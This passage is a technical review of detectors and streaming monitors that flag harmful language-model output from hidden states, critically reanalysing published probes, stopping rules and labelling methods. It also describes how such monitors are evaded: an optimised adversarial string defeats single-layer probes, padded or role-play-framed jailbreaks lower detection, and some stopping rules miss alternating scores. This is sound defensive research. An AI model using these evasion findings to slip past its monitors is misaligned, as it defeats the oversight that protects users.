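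To test whether the words decoded from intermediate layers could warn of harmful output, the researchers divided the responses into those that ended in a refusal and those that ended in harmful output. They then used the logit lens to track the ranks of two agreement words, "Okay" and "Alright", and two refusal words, "I" and "Sorry", through the layers. In the deep layers, the agreement words rose to the top and the refusal words fell in both groups. In the 32-layer model, "Okay" (in both spellings) and "Alright" together had 73% of the probability at layer 30, 94% at layer 31 and nearly all of it at layer 32.

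An alarm that treats "Okay" as compliance would therefore fire on nearly every response, including refusals. The word list for the margin from Temporal Logit Observability includes neither "Okay" nor "Alright", so at the first token the margin would compare words that the model has almost no chance of writing. Park and colleagues did not test the margin on reasoning models.

Replacing the first token can change whether the response is harmful. When the researchers forced the response to begin with the word "Safety", harmful responses on one benchmark fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Longer phrases about safety did not consistently do better. Without this intervention, the first word predicts almost nothing about the outcome, because the model nearly always starts with one of the same few words.

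*First Token Matters* also tracked a refusal signal in the hidden states. While the models processed a harmful prompt, the signal stayed fairly close to that of ordinary chat models from the same families, but it dropped sharply at the first generated token. The 8-billion-parameter model also showed a noticeable drop on harmless prompts, so the drop is not a usable alarm by itself.

One could instead use a lens to look for refusal words where the final answer begins, after the reasoning. By then the reasoning may already contain the harmful details, and the warning would come hundreds of tokens later. The hidden state at the first token is more promising, because Ri and colleagues predicted eventual refusals far better from it than from the token's text. Their predictor learned from examples which features of the hidden state mattered, without first turning it into words.

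## Training a detector on hidden states

A detector can learn to recognise harm from hidden states without decoding them into words. Its builder runs a language model on labelled examples, saves the hidden states, and trains a classifier to separate harmful cases from harmless ones. The classifier needs no word list and can use features that match no word in the vocabulary. But it learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data, which may not be harm. The builder has to decide what the label describes, which layers to read, and at which token to read them.

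### The linear probe

The simplest classifier of this kind is a linear probe:

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $h_\ell$ by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, 2 and 1, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, and $b$ is −1. The sum is 1.5 and the score is 0.82.

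Training adjusts the weights and the constant to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \ln s_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-s_i)\,\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one. A score of 0.82 adds 0.20 to this loss if the case is harmful and 1.70 if it is harmless.

For a hidden state of $d$ numbers, the probe takes about $2d$ operations per layer and token. Training also takes little compute, because the language model doesn't change. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) trained a 5,121-parameter probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-4B in 0.36 hours. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same data took 2.11 hours.

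### Most labels describe the request

Most of the high scores for such detectors are for recognising harmful requests. HERALD, the detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, is typical. Its average F1 on eight collections of harmful and harmless prompts ranged from 84.7 to 89.3, depending on which of four language models supplied the hidden states. These scores do not depend on whether the model answered or refused the prompt.

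Scores can also be high because harmful and harmless prompts are easy to tell apart. HERALD reads each hidden state along a trained direction. When the experimenters used random directions instead, the average F1 for Llama fell only from 86.3 to 77.2, while guessing would give about 50. They still trained a small network on the random readings, but the result suggests that the two groups of prompts differ in so many ways that almost any direction separates them to some extent.

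In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues trained their probes on an even easier contrast. The harmful examples were 1,000 descriptions of sexually explicit images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 short sentences about the comforts of home. In Qwen3-4B, the probes separated the two groups well from layer 1 onward. At that depth the model has done little to combine the meanings of different words, so vocabulary alone may have been enough to tell the groups apart.

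The full detector, Sentinel, combines several layers. With Qwen3-8B, it correctly classified 84.5% of a separate collection of toxic and neutral texts. But the published precision and recall imply that about 84.4% of these texts were toxic, so flagging every text would have given almost the same accuracy. They also imply that Sentinel flagged about 98% of the neutral texts. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, Sentinel detected only 5.4% of the toxic texts.

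### Recognising harm without refusing

A request detector can still be useful against jailbreaks, because hidden states often carry a signal of harm even when the model complies. Liu and colleagues found that wrapping harmful prompts in role-play and similar framing reduced refusals by 41% but reduced the performance of probes on middle layers by only 6%. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 91.1% of 5,000 jailbreak prompts.

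This is a disadvantage for an alarm that has to predict harmful responses, because the score hardly changes when new framing turns a refusal into an answer.

Jiao and Anderson found a similar gap in guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. They tested the guards on pairs of records of AI agents using software tools. Both records in a pair had the same messages and final action, but one tool description lacked information, which made the action unsafe. The guards' verdicts ranked the unsafe record higher no more often than chance, while a direction in their hidden states ranked it higher in up to 94% of pairs. The direction was not just detecting the edit, because its accuracy fell to near chance when the same edit was made to a tool the agent never used.

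The direction for unsafe tool use was nearly at right angles to the direction for openly harmful content, and each direction ranked the other's pairs less accurately than its own. A probe trained on harmful messages therefore may not detect harmful actions.

### Where the harmful output forms

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, tried to locate the layers that cause harmful output. They paired harmful prompts with nearly identical harmless ones, such as requests for tutorials on making a bomb and making a book. While a model processed the harmful prompt, they replaced one layer's activations with those from the harmless prompt. They then calculated how far this moved the next-token probabilities towards those for the harmless prompt:

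$$\mathrm{Effect} = \lVert P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}}\rVert_1 - \lVert P_{\text{replaced}} - P_{\text{harmless}}\rVert_1.$$

Each term sums the absolute differences in probability over the whole vocabulary. In six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, the effect was near zero in the middle layers, positive in the late ones and negative in the very last. Most of the positive effect came from the multilayer perceptrons, not attention. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that early layers register the harmfulness of a prompt and late layers produce the harmful output.

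This agrees with the evidence that refusals form late, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The measure covers only the next token, and it reflects the change of topic from bombs to books as well as the change in harmfulness. In the bomb example, replacing layer 22 changed the most likely token from "calor" to "shelter", and neither word looks like the start of a harmful answer or a refusal.

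The description of the method also can't be quite right. For prompts of equal length, replacing every hidden state at a layer, as the paper describes, would have made the rest of the computation match the harmless run exactly, so every layer would have shown the same, maximum effect. The program probably replaced something narrower, such as what each layer adds to the hidden state.

### Which layers to read

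Some detectors combine many layers instead of choosing one. An early example, *EEG-Defender* (Zhao, Dou and Huang, 2024), computes two average hidden states at each layer, one for harmless prompts and one for harmful prompts that the model had refused. A layer votes "harmful" if a new prompt's hidden state is closer to the harmful average. For Vicuna-7B, the system counts votes over the first 24 of 32 layers and refuses the prompt if more than 12 are "harmful". The alarm can therefore come as early as layer 13, before the model has written anything.

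Across ten types of jailbreak, this cut the success rate from 87.3% to 8.4% for Vicuna and from 27.1% to 5.7% for Llama-2-7B-chat, both of which are now old models. Of 300 harmless prompts, Vicuna answered 20 fewer than before and Llama 2 answered six fewer. The researchers also tested how well each layer could be used to detect harmful prompts that the models had failed to refuse. Accuracy was above 80% up to layer 12 and lower in later layers.

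HERALD instead trains a separate direction for each layer, using linear discriminant analysis:

$$v_\ell \propto S_\ell^{-1}\,(\mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}}).$$

The difference between the two average hidden states, $\mu$, points from harmless to harmful. The matrix $S_\ell$ describes how much hidden states vary within each group, and its inverse gives less weight to directions in which they vary widely. This correction raised the average F1 by only 0.5 to 0.8 points over using $\mu$ alone.

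HERALD then measures the cosine between each layer's hidden state and that layer's direction, which gives 32 numbers for a 32-layer model. It summarises them in seven features, including the last value, the average, the total rise, the share of steps that go up, and the first layer to pass a set threshold. A network with 288 parameters turns these features into a verdict. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* compares the F1 for different sets of layers:

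| Layers read | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third (up to layer 10) | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| Middle third (11–21) | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Last third (22 onward) | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| Best eight layers | 85.9 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| All layers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

A detector that reads every layer scores about a point higher than one that reads only the best single layer, but it has to wait for the last layer. Reading only the middle third lowers the score by about two points but lets the detector raise an alarm at layer 21 of 32.

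The best layer also depends on the task. For the agent records, Jiao and Anderson found that a probe on Qwen3-4B did best at layer 22 of 36, with an F1 of 80.9 on validation data compared with 79.0 at the last layer. Since this model serves only as a detector, an operator can remove the 14 layers above layer 22 and save about 39% of the computation. The probe reads a complete record, so it raises the alarm only after the agent has acted. When the researchers left each test collection out of training, the average F1 dropped from 80.7 to 62.6, just above the best guard model's 61.1.

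Combining layers may also make a detector harder to evade. Liu and colleagues used an automated attack to optimise a string of text against their detector, with full access to its parameters. The attack always evaded a probe on one layer, after an average of 13 steps, but its success rate against several layers was at most 58% after up to 500 steps. An attack that also had to keep the hidden states close to those of a refused prompt failed completely, but a real attacker would have no reason to do this.

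### Rising and falling signals

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports that HERALD's readings rise steadily with depth for harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, and stay flat or fluctuate for harmless ones. Hoffend (2025) reported a different pattern in the 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For plain harmful prompts, the signal peaked at layers 75 to 77 and then fell by 6% to 13%. For 60 jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%. Hoffend suggests that late layers may override a warning in the middle ones, but also lists other explanations.

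The two studies measure different things. HERALD's directions come from training on harmful and harmless prompts. Hoffend trained nothing and compared three prompts at each layer:

$$D_\ell = \mathrm{dist}(\text{base}, \text{variant}) - \mathrm{dist}(\text{base}, \text{paraphrase}),$$

where dist is one minus the cosine between two hidden states. This difference responds to any contrast between the prompts, including topic and format. For plain harmful prompts, the base is a harmless question and the variant a harmful one. In the jailbreak example, however, the base asks how to break into a car, and the variant asks the same thing after a fake system message that cancels the safety guidelines.

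Since both versions make the same request, a falling signal means the model's hidden states for the two are becoming more alike. That could happen because the model is about to refuse both. Hoffend also had no harmless prompts in jailbreak format for comparison, so the drop is not good evidence that late layers override a warning.

EEG-Defender's late layers were probably weaker because of its training data, in which every harmful example was a prompt that the model had refused. Refusals form in late layers, so a classifier there can learn to recognise a coming refusal, and a successful jailbreak will then look harmless to it. HERALD's training data came from WildGuard, which includes jailbreaks labelled by what they ask for.

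Adding harmful prompts that the model did not refuse does not help every method. When Zhao, Dou and Huang included such prompts for Vicuna, jailbreak success rose from 8.4% to 12.1% and the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 89.0% to 84.7%. The extra prompts probably moved the average for harmful prompts closer to the average for harmless ones.

### Which token to read

Most request detectors read the last token of the prompt, the only one whose hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. With Llama, HERALD's F1 was 86.3 at the last token, 84.1 for an average over all tokens, and 80.6 at the first token. The first-token score is suspiciously high, because the hidden state there contains no information about the rest of the prompt. Either the first token alone is almost enough to predict the label, or the experimenters read a different token from the one they describe.

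Liu and colleagues found that averaging hidden states lowered accuracy much more. On one collection of disguised sexual prompts, accuracy was 33% with averaging, about 60 percentage points lower than with the last token. They conclude that averaging dilutes the signal. But one of the two verdicts, applied to every prompt, would have been right at least half the time. Accuracy of 33% therefore suggests that the probe's threshold or direction did not carry over from the training data, rather than that averaging removed the information.

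A detector that reads only the last token gives an attacker an obvious target. When the experimenters added 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts, HERALD's F1 fell from 86.3 to 81.5. The F1 of a version that used the highest reading from any layer fell less, from 85.9 to 83.8.

### Predicting the response from its first token

A detector that reads only the prompt misses the effect of random sampling, which can determine whether the model refuses. ForeSight, the detector by Wang and colleagues, therefore reads the hidden states just after the model writes its first token. Waiting for that token shortens the warning by 20 milliseconds at 50 tokens a second. ForeSight's labels are also based on the finished response rather than the request.

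ForeSight first reduces the hidden states to a small set of numbers:

1. At each layer, it trains a linear classifier with a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero.
2. It ranks the positions in the hidden state by how strongly their weights favour one class over the other. It keeps the top positions until they account for 35% of the total. If the strengths are 3, 3, 2 and 2, it keeps the first two.
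3. It uses k-means clustering to group positions whose values rise and fall together across the training examples, and replaces each group with its average.
4. It multiplies each layer's averages by a weight based on that layer's F1 on validation data. The worst layer gets a weight of 0 and the best gets 1. Layers with F1 scores of 60, 70 and 80 would get weights of 0, 0.5 and 1.
5. It joins the results from all layers and passes them to a small neural network, which flags the response if its score is at least 0.5.

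For Mistral-7B, selection and clustering reduced the hidden states from 131,072 numbers to 640. With Llama-3.1-8B on the HarmEval benchmark, they also improved accuracy, but only by four responses out of 86, which could easily be chance. A classifier got 64 right using the full hidden states, 66 after selection, and 68 after selection and clustering.

The published scores need some correction before one can compare ForeSight with other detectors. An F1 averaged over the harmful and harmless classes cannot exceed the accuracy. If a detector makes $e$ errors on $n$ responses, a class with $x$ correctly classified responses has an F1 of $2x/(2x+e)$, and the average over the two classes is at most $(n-e)/n$, which is the accuracy.

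This rule shows that the F1 and accuracy headings are swapped in the paper's two tables comparing the steps of the method on Llama-3.1-8B. One of them gives an accuracy of 78.50 and an F1 of 79.07 on HarmEval. The main results table correctly gives 79.07 as the accuracy and 78.50 as the F1, because 68 of 86 responses is 79.07%, while 78.50% of 86 is not a whole number.

The main table also mixes two kinds of F1. ForeSight's scores are averages over both classes. The scores for Latent Guard, a hidden-state detector from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, match the F1 for the harmful class alone. Recalculating them as averages gives a fairer comparison:

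| Benchmark | ForeSight, Llama-3.1-8B | Latent Guard, Llama-3.1-8B | ForeSight, Qwen3-8B | Latent Guard, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 78.5 | 60.7 | 83.1 | 74.5 |
| S-Eval | 73.7 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 64.2 |
| CatQA | 63.7 | 42.4 | 74.5 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.3 | 80.0 | 81.5 | 77.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 70.5 | 58.1 | 72.5 | 73.5 |

ForeSight leads Latent Guard by an average of 19 points in the published figures. Its lead falls to about 8 points in the recalculated figures, and it is slightly behind in two of the ten tests. The Qwen3 scores on HarmEval and CatQA mean little because each depends on one or two harmful responses.

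ForeSight also beat guard models and general-purpose models that were given the first ten tokens of the response. According to the paper's main text, these models also received the user's prompt, but the instructions printed in the paper describe their input as only the beginning of the response. The instructions also told them to answer "safe" when the text was too short to judge. Their low scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a text classifier could perform.

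### How many harmful responses ForeSight catches

Wang and colleagues give no detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, but one can work out the rates at their threshold of 0.5 for some of the tests. F1 and accuracy together determine how many verdicts were right in each class. In five tests with more than one harmful response, a text classifier trained on the same data flagged nothing, so its accuracy gives the number of harmless responses. The results are:

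| Test | Harmful responses detected | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmEval | 27 of 34 (79%) | 11 of 52 (21%) |
| Llama, S-Eval | 34 of 59 (58%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Llama, WildJailbreak | 16 of 29 (55%) | 11 of 73 (15%) |
| Qwen3, S-Eval | 6 of 16 (38%) | 3 of 161 (2%) |
| Qwen3, WildJailbreak | 12 of 21 (57%) | 10 of 88 (11%) |
| All five | 95 of 159 (60%) | 47 of 474 (10%) |

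This signal is useful after a single token, but it produces far too many false alarms for a detector that stops responses by itself. If one response in 100 were harmful, these rates would produce about 16 false alarms for every correct one. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more harmful responses, and these tests are too small to measure the resulting error rates. Llama's HarmEval test has only 52 harmless responses, so a single false alarm is a rate of 1.9%. An operator would need a much larger test at a fixed false-alarm rate of, say, 1%.

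The test cases were also easier than real traffic because they excluded responses on which the three judge models disagreed. This filter removed 24% of Llama's responses and 13% of Qwen3's, but among responses that at least one judge labeled harmful, it removed 47% for Llama and 67% for Qwen3. For Qwen3, it discarded 229 responses that two judges labeled harmful and kept 227 that all three did. On the discarded responses, ForeSight's score tended to rise with the number of harmful labels, but the correlation averaged only 0.34.

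Some of ForeSight's errors suggest that it still partly detects harmful requests, even though its labels describe responses. Its false alarms include sensitive prompts that received safe or evasive responses. It also missed harmful responses that contained disclaimers or followed a role-play prompt.

ForeSight performs much worse on prompts from benchmarks it wasn't trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, its average F1 fell from 73.1 to 52.3 for Llama, only slightly better than random guessing, and from 76.7 to 63.3 for Qwen3.

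### Before or after the first token

Wang and colleagues tested what the first token adds by applying a ForeSight classifier to hidden states from just before that token. The classifier was less accurate there, and they conclude that the first token provides extra information. This is plausible, because the first token can steer the rest of the response. But they had trained the classifier only on hidden states from after the first token, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from the change in position. A fair comparison would need a separate classifier trained for each position.

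An early score also allows a milder intervention than stopping the model. For 25 HarmEval prompts that had led Llama to write harmful responses, Wang and colleagues drew a new first token whenever ForeSight predicted harm. They found a low-risk token for 21 prompts, and 17 of the new responses were safe. They did not compare this with redrawing the token without a detector, which would also make some responses safe by chance.

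The classifier trained at the first token still worked at later positions in Llama's responses, but it became less accurate in Qwen3's. A detector that monitors the whole response may therefore need training on later tokens too.

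## Raising the alarm while text is being written

ForeSight scores a response only once, while a streaming monitor scores every token. Over a 500-token response, the monitor has 500 chances to catch harmful text or to stop a harmless answer by mistake. It therefore needs a rule for deciding from many scores whether to stop the response. It also needs scores that rise when the harmful text begins, not whenever the topic is sensitive.

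### Repeated testing

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000. If its errors at different tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless response of $n$ tokens is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n,$$

which is 4.9% for 500 tokens and 18% for 2,000. Keeping the rate at 1% over 500 tokens would require an error rate of about one token in 50,000.

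Neighbouring hidden states reflect almost the same text, so a monitor that is wrong about one token will often be wrong about the next. This concentrates its errors in fewer responses. The false-alarm rate for a 500-token response can't exceed 5% however the errors are related, but it could be far lower, so an operator has to measure it by running the monitor on complete harmless responses. Zibakhsh and colleagues did this with 1,703 safe responses. Their 5% limit allowed the monitor to flag 85 of them, counting a flag at any point in the response, and their 1% limit allowed 17. A threshold set this way is valid only for responses of similar length.

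Guard models built for finished text do badly when they check a response repeatedly as it is written. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran several of them at the end of every sentence. On one test set, Llama Guard 3 flagged 59.4% of safe responses at some point, although it had an F1 of 91.8 on complete responses. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier on complete responses. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when it read them whole and 36.8% when it read them token by token. These false alarms come partly from repeated testing and partly from the lack of unfinished text in the classifiers' training data.

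Statisticians have developed tests that allow for repeated looks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one called E-valuator, which keeps a running ratio. Applied to harm, the ratio after token $t$ is

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{harmful}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_{\text{safe}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)},$$

where the top is how likely the scores so far would be in a harmful response and the bottom is how likely they would be in a safe one. In safe responses this ratio averages 1 at every token. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ to at most $\alpha$, however long the response is. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor stops the response when the ratio reaches 20. If each new score is twice as likely in a harmful response, the ratio goes 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, and the alarm comes at the fifth token.

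A long harmless opening delays this alarm. If each of the first 100 scores is 0.9 times as likely in a harmful response as in a harmless one, the ratio falls to about 0.00003 and must then double 20 times to reach 20. The guarantee assumes that both probabilities are correct, but an operator has to estimate them from examples. A less cautious version sets the threshold from a calibration sample. It can catch more harmful responses, but its false-alarm limit holds only with high probability over the choice of sample.

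*TRACE* (2026) uses the repeated-testing formula itself as the score. At each token its detector predicts a hazard $q_i$ between 0 and 1, and it combines the hazards into a total risk:

$$R_t = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i).$$

The cumulative risk can never fall as the response gets longer. With a hazard of 0.001 at every token, it passes 0.5 after 693 tokens, even if the response is harmless. Training lowers the cumulative risk for safe responses, but a safe response much longer than the training examples could still cross the threshold.

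### Rules for stopping

Most monitors use simpler rules. The table applies four of them to made-up scores:

| Scores at successive tokens | One token at 0.70 or more | Average of four tokens at 0.70 or more | Three tokens in a row at 0.70 or more | One token at 0.975 or two in a row at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single spike: 0.10, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | stops at token 2 | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
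| Two-token answer: 0.80, 0.98 | stops at token 1 | no alarm | no alarm | stops at token 2 |
| Gradual rise: 0.50, 0.72, 0.74, 0.76 | stops at token 2 | no alarm | stops at token 4 | stops at token 3 |
| Alternating: 0.95, 0.40, 0.95, 0.40 | stops at token 1 | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |

Averaging scores over recent tokens, as Anthropic does in its classifiers, removes isolated spikes but delays the alarm. Suppose the window is 16 tokens, the alarm threshold is 0.70, and the scores jump from 0.05 to 0.95 when harmful text begins. The average reaches the threshold only after 12 harmful tokens. A harmful phrase of five tokens raises it only to 0.33, so the monitor misses the phrase.

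Requiring consecutive flags also removes spikes. Qwen3Guard-Stream, an open guard model that scores every token, requires two in a row. If errors were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate in the 500-token example from 4.9% to about one response in 200,000. The real gain is much smaller because errors cluster. If half of all false flags are followed by another, the rule removes only about half of the false alarms. The rule also misses harmful text whose scores alternate between high and low, and requiring three flags in a row makes it impossible to stop a two-token answer.

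The streaming content monitor built by Li and colleagues counts flagged tokens anywhere in the response and stops it when the count reaches $k$. As they raised $k$, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while the detection rate fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. The count never resets, so false flags add up in long responses. With $k$ set to 10, a monitor that wrongly flags one token in 100 would stop a harmless response after about 1,000 tokens.

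The last column of the table shows the two-part rule from *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026). The model is a separate guard with 0.8 billion parameters that reads the prompt and scores each token of the response. The high threshold for one token catches very short harmful answers, and the lower threshold for two tokens catches responses that become harmful gradually. Lenin and colleagues considered only rules that could stop a harmful response of one to three tokens. Rules that need longer runs of tokens can miss these short responses but still do well on benchmarks, where most harmful responses are long.

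The two-part rule still misses alternating scores and scores that stay just below 0.70. It also ends a harmless response if a single token is mistakenly scored at 0.975.

### Labels for single tokens

Most safety datasets have one label for each response. Suppose the first 80 tokens of a response describe a pesticide's history and the rest explain how to make it. If the training program copies the label "harmful" to every token, the monitor learns to give high scores to the history, which is harmless on its own.

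Marking the onset avoids this. If the harmful part starts at token $o$, the label for token $t$ becomes

$$y_t = \begin{cases}0 & t<o\\ 1 & t\ge o,\end{cases}$$

and every token of a safe response gets 0. The label depends on content, not on the opening. A response that begins with a refusal and then gives the instructions anyway has its onset where the instructions begin. HaloGuard 2.0's training gives extra weight to the 16 tokens on either side of the onset, because these determine when the alarm goes off.

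Zibakhsh and colleagues measured how much such labels help their monitor, ToRA. When they trained it only on the last token of each response, it classified finished responses well but detected just 19.9% of harmful responses during streaming, with the false-alarm rate limited to 5%. Adding labels at 128 random positions in each response raised detection to 83.5%. An existing guard model identified where harm began. In a small pilot without these onsets, ToRA still detected 85.0% of harmful responses, but typically 25 tokens after the onset instead of five. Most of the detection therefore seems to come from training on unfinished text, while the onsets mainly make it faster.

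Onset labels, which mark where harm begins in a text, are hard to produce. To label FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompt–response pairs, Li and colleagues had a language model find the harmful sentences, then marked every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful. The Sing Team at Ant Group checked these labels by hand and found many errors (*SingProbe Technical Report*, 2026). They argue that harm usually comes from a combination of words, so a single word often has no stable label.

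Their own monitor, SingProbe, learns from whole-response labels but does not treat all tokens equally. It is a small classifier that reads the writing model's hidden states at three layers. During training, each token's share of the loss is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{\beta p_t/T}}{\sum_j e^{\beta p_j/T}},$$

where $p_t$ is the probe's current score for the token and $T$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With $\beta=1$, $T=0.25$ and scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the shares are 4%, 4% and 92%. In a harmful response, the harmless opening then has little effect on training. In a safe response, the highest score is the likeliest false alarm, and training pushes it down hardest. The factor $\beta$ starts near zero, which gives all tokens equal weight until the scores differ enough to be informative.

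This raised the average AUROC for single tokens across three test sets from 0.923, with equal weights throughout, to 0.948. A similar loss from Anthropic did equally well.

### When a monitor relies on the prompt

Onset labels don't help if nearly every onset is at the first token. In HaloGuard 2.0's first training set, 97.8% of the 144,721 harmful responses were harmful from the start. A monitor could therefore get most labels right by learning which prompts lead to harmful responses, without learning to recognise harm in the response itself.

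Lenin and colleagues tested for this shortcut with 332 matched pairs. Each pair had one prompt, a response that turned harmful partway through, and a similar response that stayed safe. A monitor handles a pair correctly if it flags only the harmful response. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 gave these results:

| Responses flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the harmful one | 13.9% |
| Both | 45.8% |
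| Neither | 40.4% |
| Only the safe one | 0% |

On the harmful responses, the monitor's first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harmful text began. Lenin and colleagues conclude that the monitor was reacting to the prompt. They argue that if it were reacting to the responses, it would occasionally flag only the safe response, which it never did. That argument is weak, because a monitor that classified every response correctly would never flag only the safe response either. The stronger evidence is that it flagged so many safe responses and raised its alarms so early.

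The benchmarks showed a similar pattern. In an intermediate version of the model, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens. The average score at the first token was 0.59 for harmless responses that the monitor went on to flag and 0.24 for the others. One token could hardly explain a gap that large, so most of it probably came from the prompt.

When Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching harmful ones, the monitor's false-alarm rate halved, but its detection rate fell by 17 points. The monitor had apparently learned to treat whole topics as safe.

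They then built a second training set of 106,043 responses in matched pairs. About half of the harmful responses open with safe text, and the same model wrote both responses in a pair. They learned that this last condition matters from an early attempt in which different models wrote the two responses. Retraining on those pairs raised the score on the matched-pair test from 13.9% to 88% but raised the average F1 on six benchmarks by only 0.16 points, probably because the monitor had learned to recognise each model's writing style.

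For the released version, Lenin and colleagues retrained a copy of the monitor on the corrected pairs and averaged its parameters with those of the original. The average F1 on the six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38%. They give no matched-pair score for this version, so the 88% may not hold for it.

Averaging also undoes some of the correction. In an earlier round of training, the retrained model detected 72.6% of the harm that began partway through a response, while the averaged model detected 47.6%. The averaged model was still chosen because its F1 on the benchmarks was 81.0, against 76.3 for the retrained model. An operator who mainly wants to catch harm that begins partway through a response might prefer the retrained model.

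### Foresight or error

Other monitors also raise the alarm before harmful text begins. In *NExT-Guard*, human annotators marked the first harmful token in 300 responses. Two monitors trained on token labels, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and the streaming content monitor, tended to raise the alarm well before that token.

NExT-Guard raised alarms close to the marked onsets of harmful text, although it uses no token labels. It applies a sparse autoencoder to the hidden states of an existing guard model. The autoencoder is a network that rewrites each hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. NExT-Guard picks about 32 features that are much more active in harmful examples than in safe ones and stops the response when their weighted sum passes a threshold. Features from layer 18 worked about as well as those from layer 27, and both gave F1 scores about 20 points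 higher than features from layer 9.

This comparison is limited because the researchers chose responses in which the harmful part was easy to locate. They also compared the overall distribution of alarm positions with the distribution of onsets, not the alarm and onset in each response. If the harmful part began 20% of the way through one response and 80% of the way through another, a monitor that fired at 80% in the first and 20% in the second would match the distribution perfectly.

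Li and colleagues report that the streaming content monitor needs to read only 18% of a response on average, and that it catches over 80% of harmful responses within the first 30% of their tokens. Both figures are measured from the start of the response, so an alarm raised before any harm appears improves them.

The streaming content monitor does more than classify the prompt. In FineHarm, 37.5% of the harmless responses answer harmful prompts, yet the largest version of the monitor flagged only 2.3% of harmless responses. But many of the harmless responses to harmful prompts are probably refusals, which a monitor can identify from their opening words. It could then flag every other response to a harmful prompt early, without detecting where the harm begins.

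An early alarm could still be useful if the monitor detects that harm is coming. Checking whether it does requires seeing what else could have followed the same opening. In *SingProbe Technical Report*, the Sing Team took 500 prompts, each with the safe opening of a response, and recorded SingProbe's score at the end of the opening. The model then continued each opening eight times, and a separate guard model judged the results. About 2% of the continuations were harmful in the group with the lowest scores and 43% in the group with the highest, compared with 12% overall.

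The score therefore contains information about harm that the model has not yet written. But an alarm triggered by scores in the highest group would have stopped more safe continuations than harmful ones. The experiment also compared different prompts, so a monitor that used only the prompt could have produced the same pattern.

A second experiment reduced this problem by using 16 openings that could lead to either safe or harmful text. The Sing Team sampled 24 continuations of 64 tokens from each opening, scored them, and had the model continue each one eight more times. Removing the half with the highest scores lowered the share of harmful responses from 76% to 53%, which means about 99% of the responses in the removed half were harmful. Many of the 64-token passages in that half therefore probably contained harmful text already, in which case the score was detecting harm rather than predicting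 it.

The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 also flagged the safe response in 152 of the 198 matched pairs where it flagged the harmful one, which suggests that its early alarms were mostly errors. SingProbe can predict harmful text to some extent before it appears, but not well enough to justify stopping a response. Because sampling is random, an alarm raised before harmful text begins can only give the probability that it will follow.

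An operator could instead use such an alarm to trigger a second check, as the monitor in *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does. A token-level guard might wrongly flag the word "overdose" in a text about preventing overdoses. When FreoStream's guard flags a token, a second version of the same model predicts the rest of the response, reasons about the whole, and gives a verdict. The system stops the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

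On four benchmarks of sensitive but harmless requests, the second check cut the share of responses wrongly blocked from 28.7% to 7.2%. The success rate of jailbreaks rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. The second check runs while the model keeps writing, so harmful text can reach the user before the check finishes unless the service holds it back.

### Three designs at the same false-alarm budget

Zibakhsh and colleagues compared three designs at the same false-alarm budgets, all monitoring Qwen3-0.6B:

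- Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate guard model of the same size as the writing model. It has its own parameters and its own memory of the text.
- SingProbe reads hidden states that the writing model has already computed.
- ToRA is an adapter, a small set of trained changes to the writing model's own layers. It shares the first 14 of 28 layers with the writing model and runs a modified copy of the other 14.

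ToRA's changes apply to the multilayer perceptrons. Where the writing model multiplies a vector $x$ by a matrix $W$, the adapter computes

$$Wx + s\,B(Ax),$$

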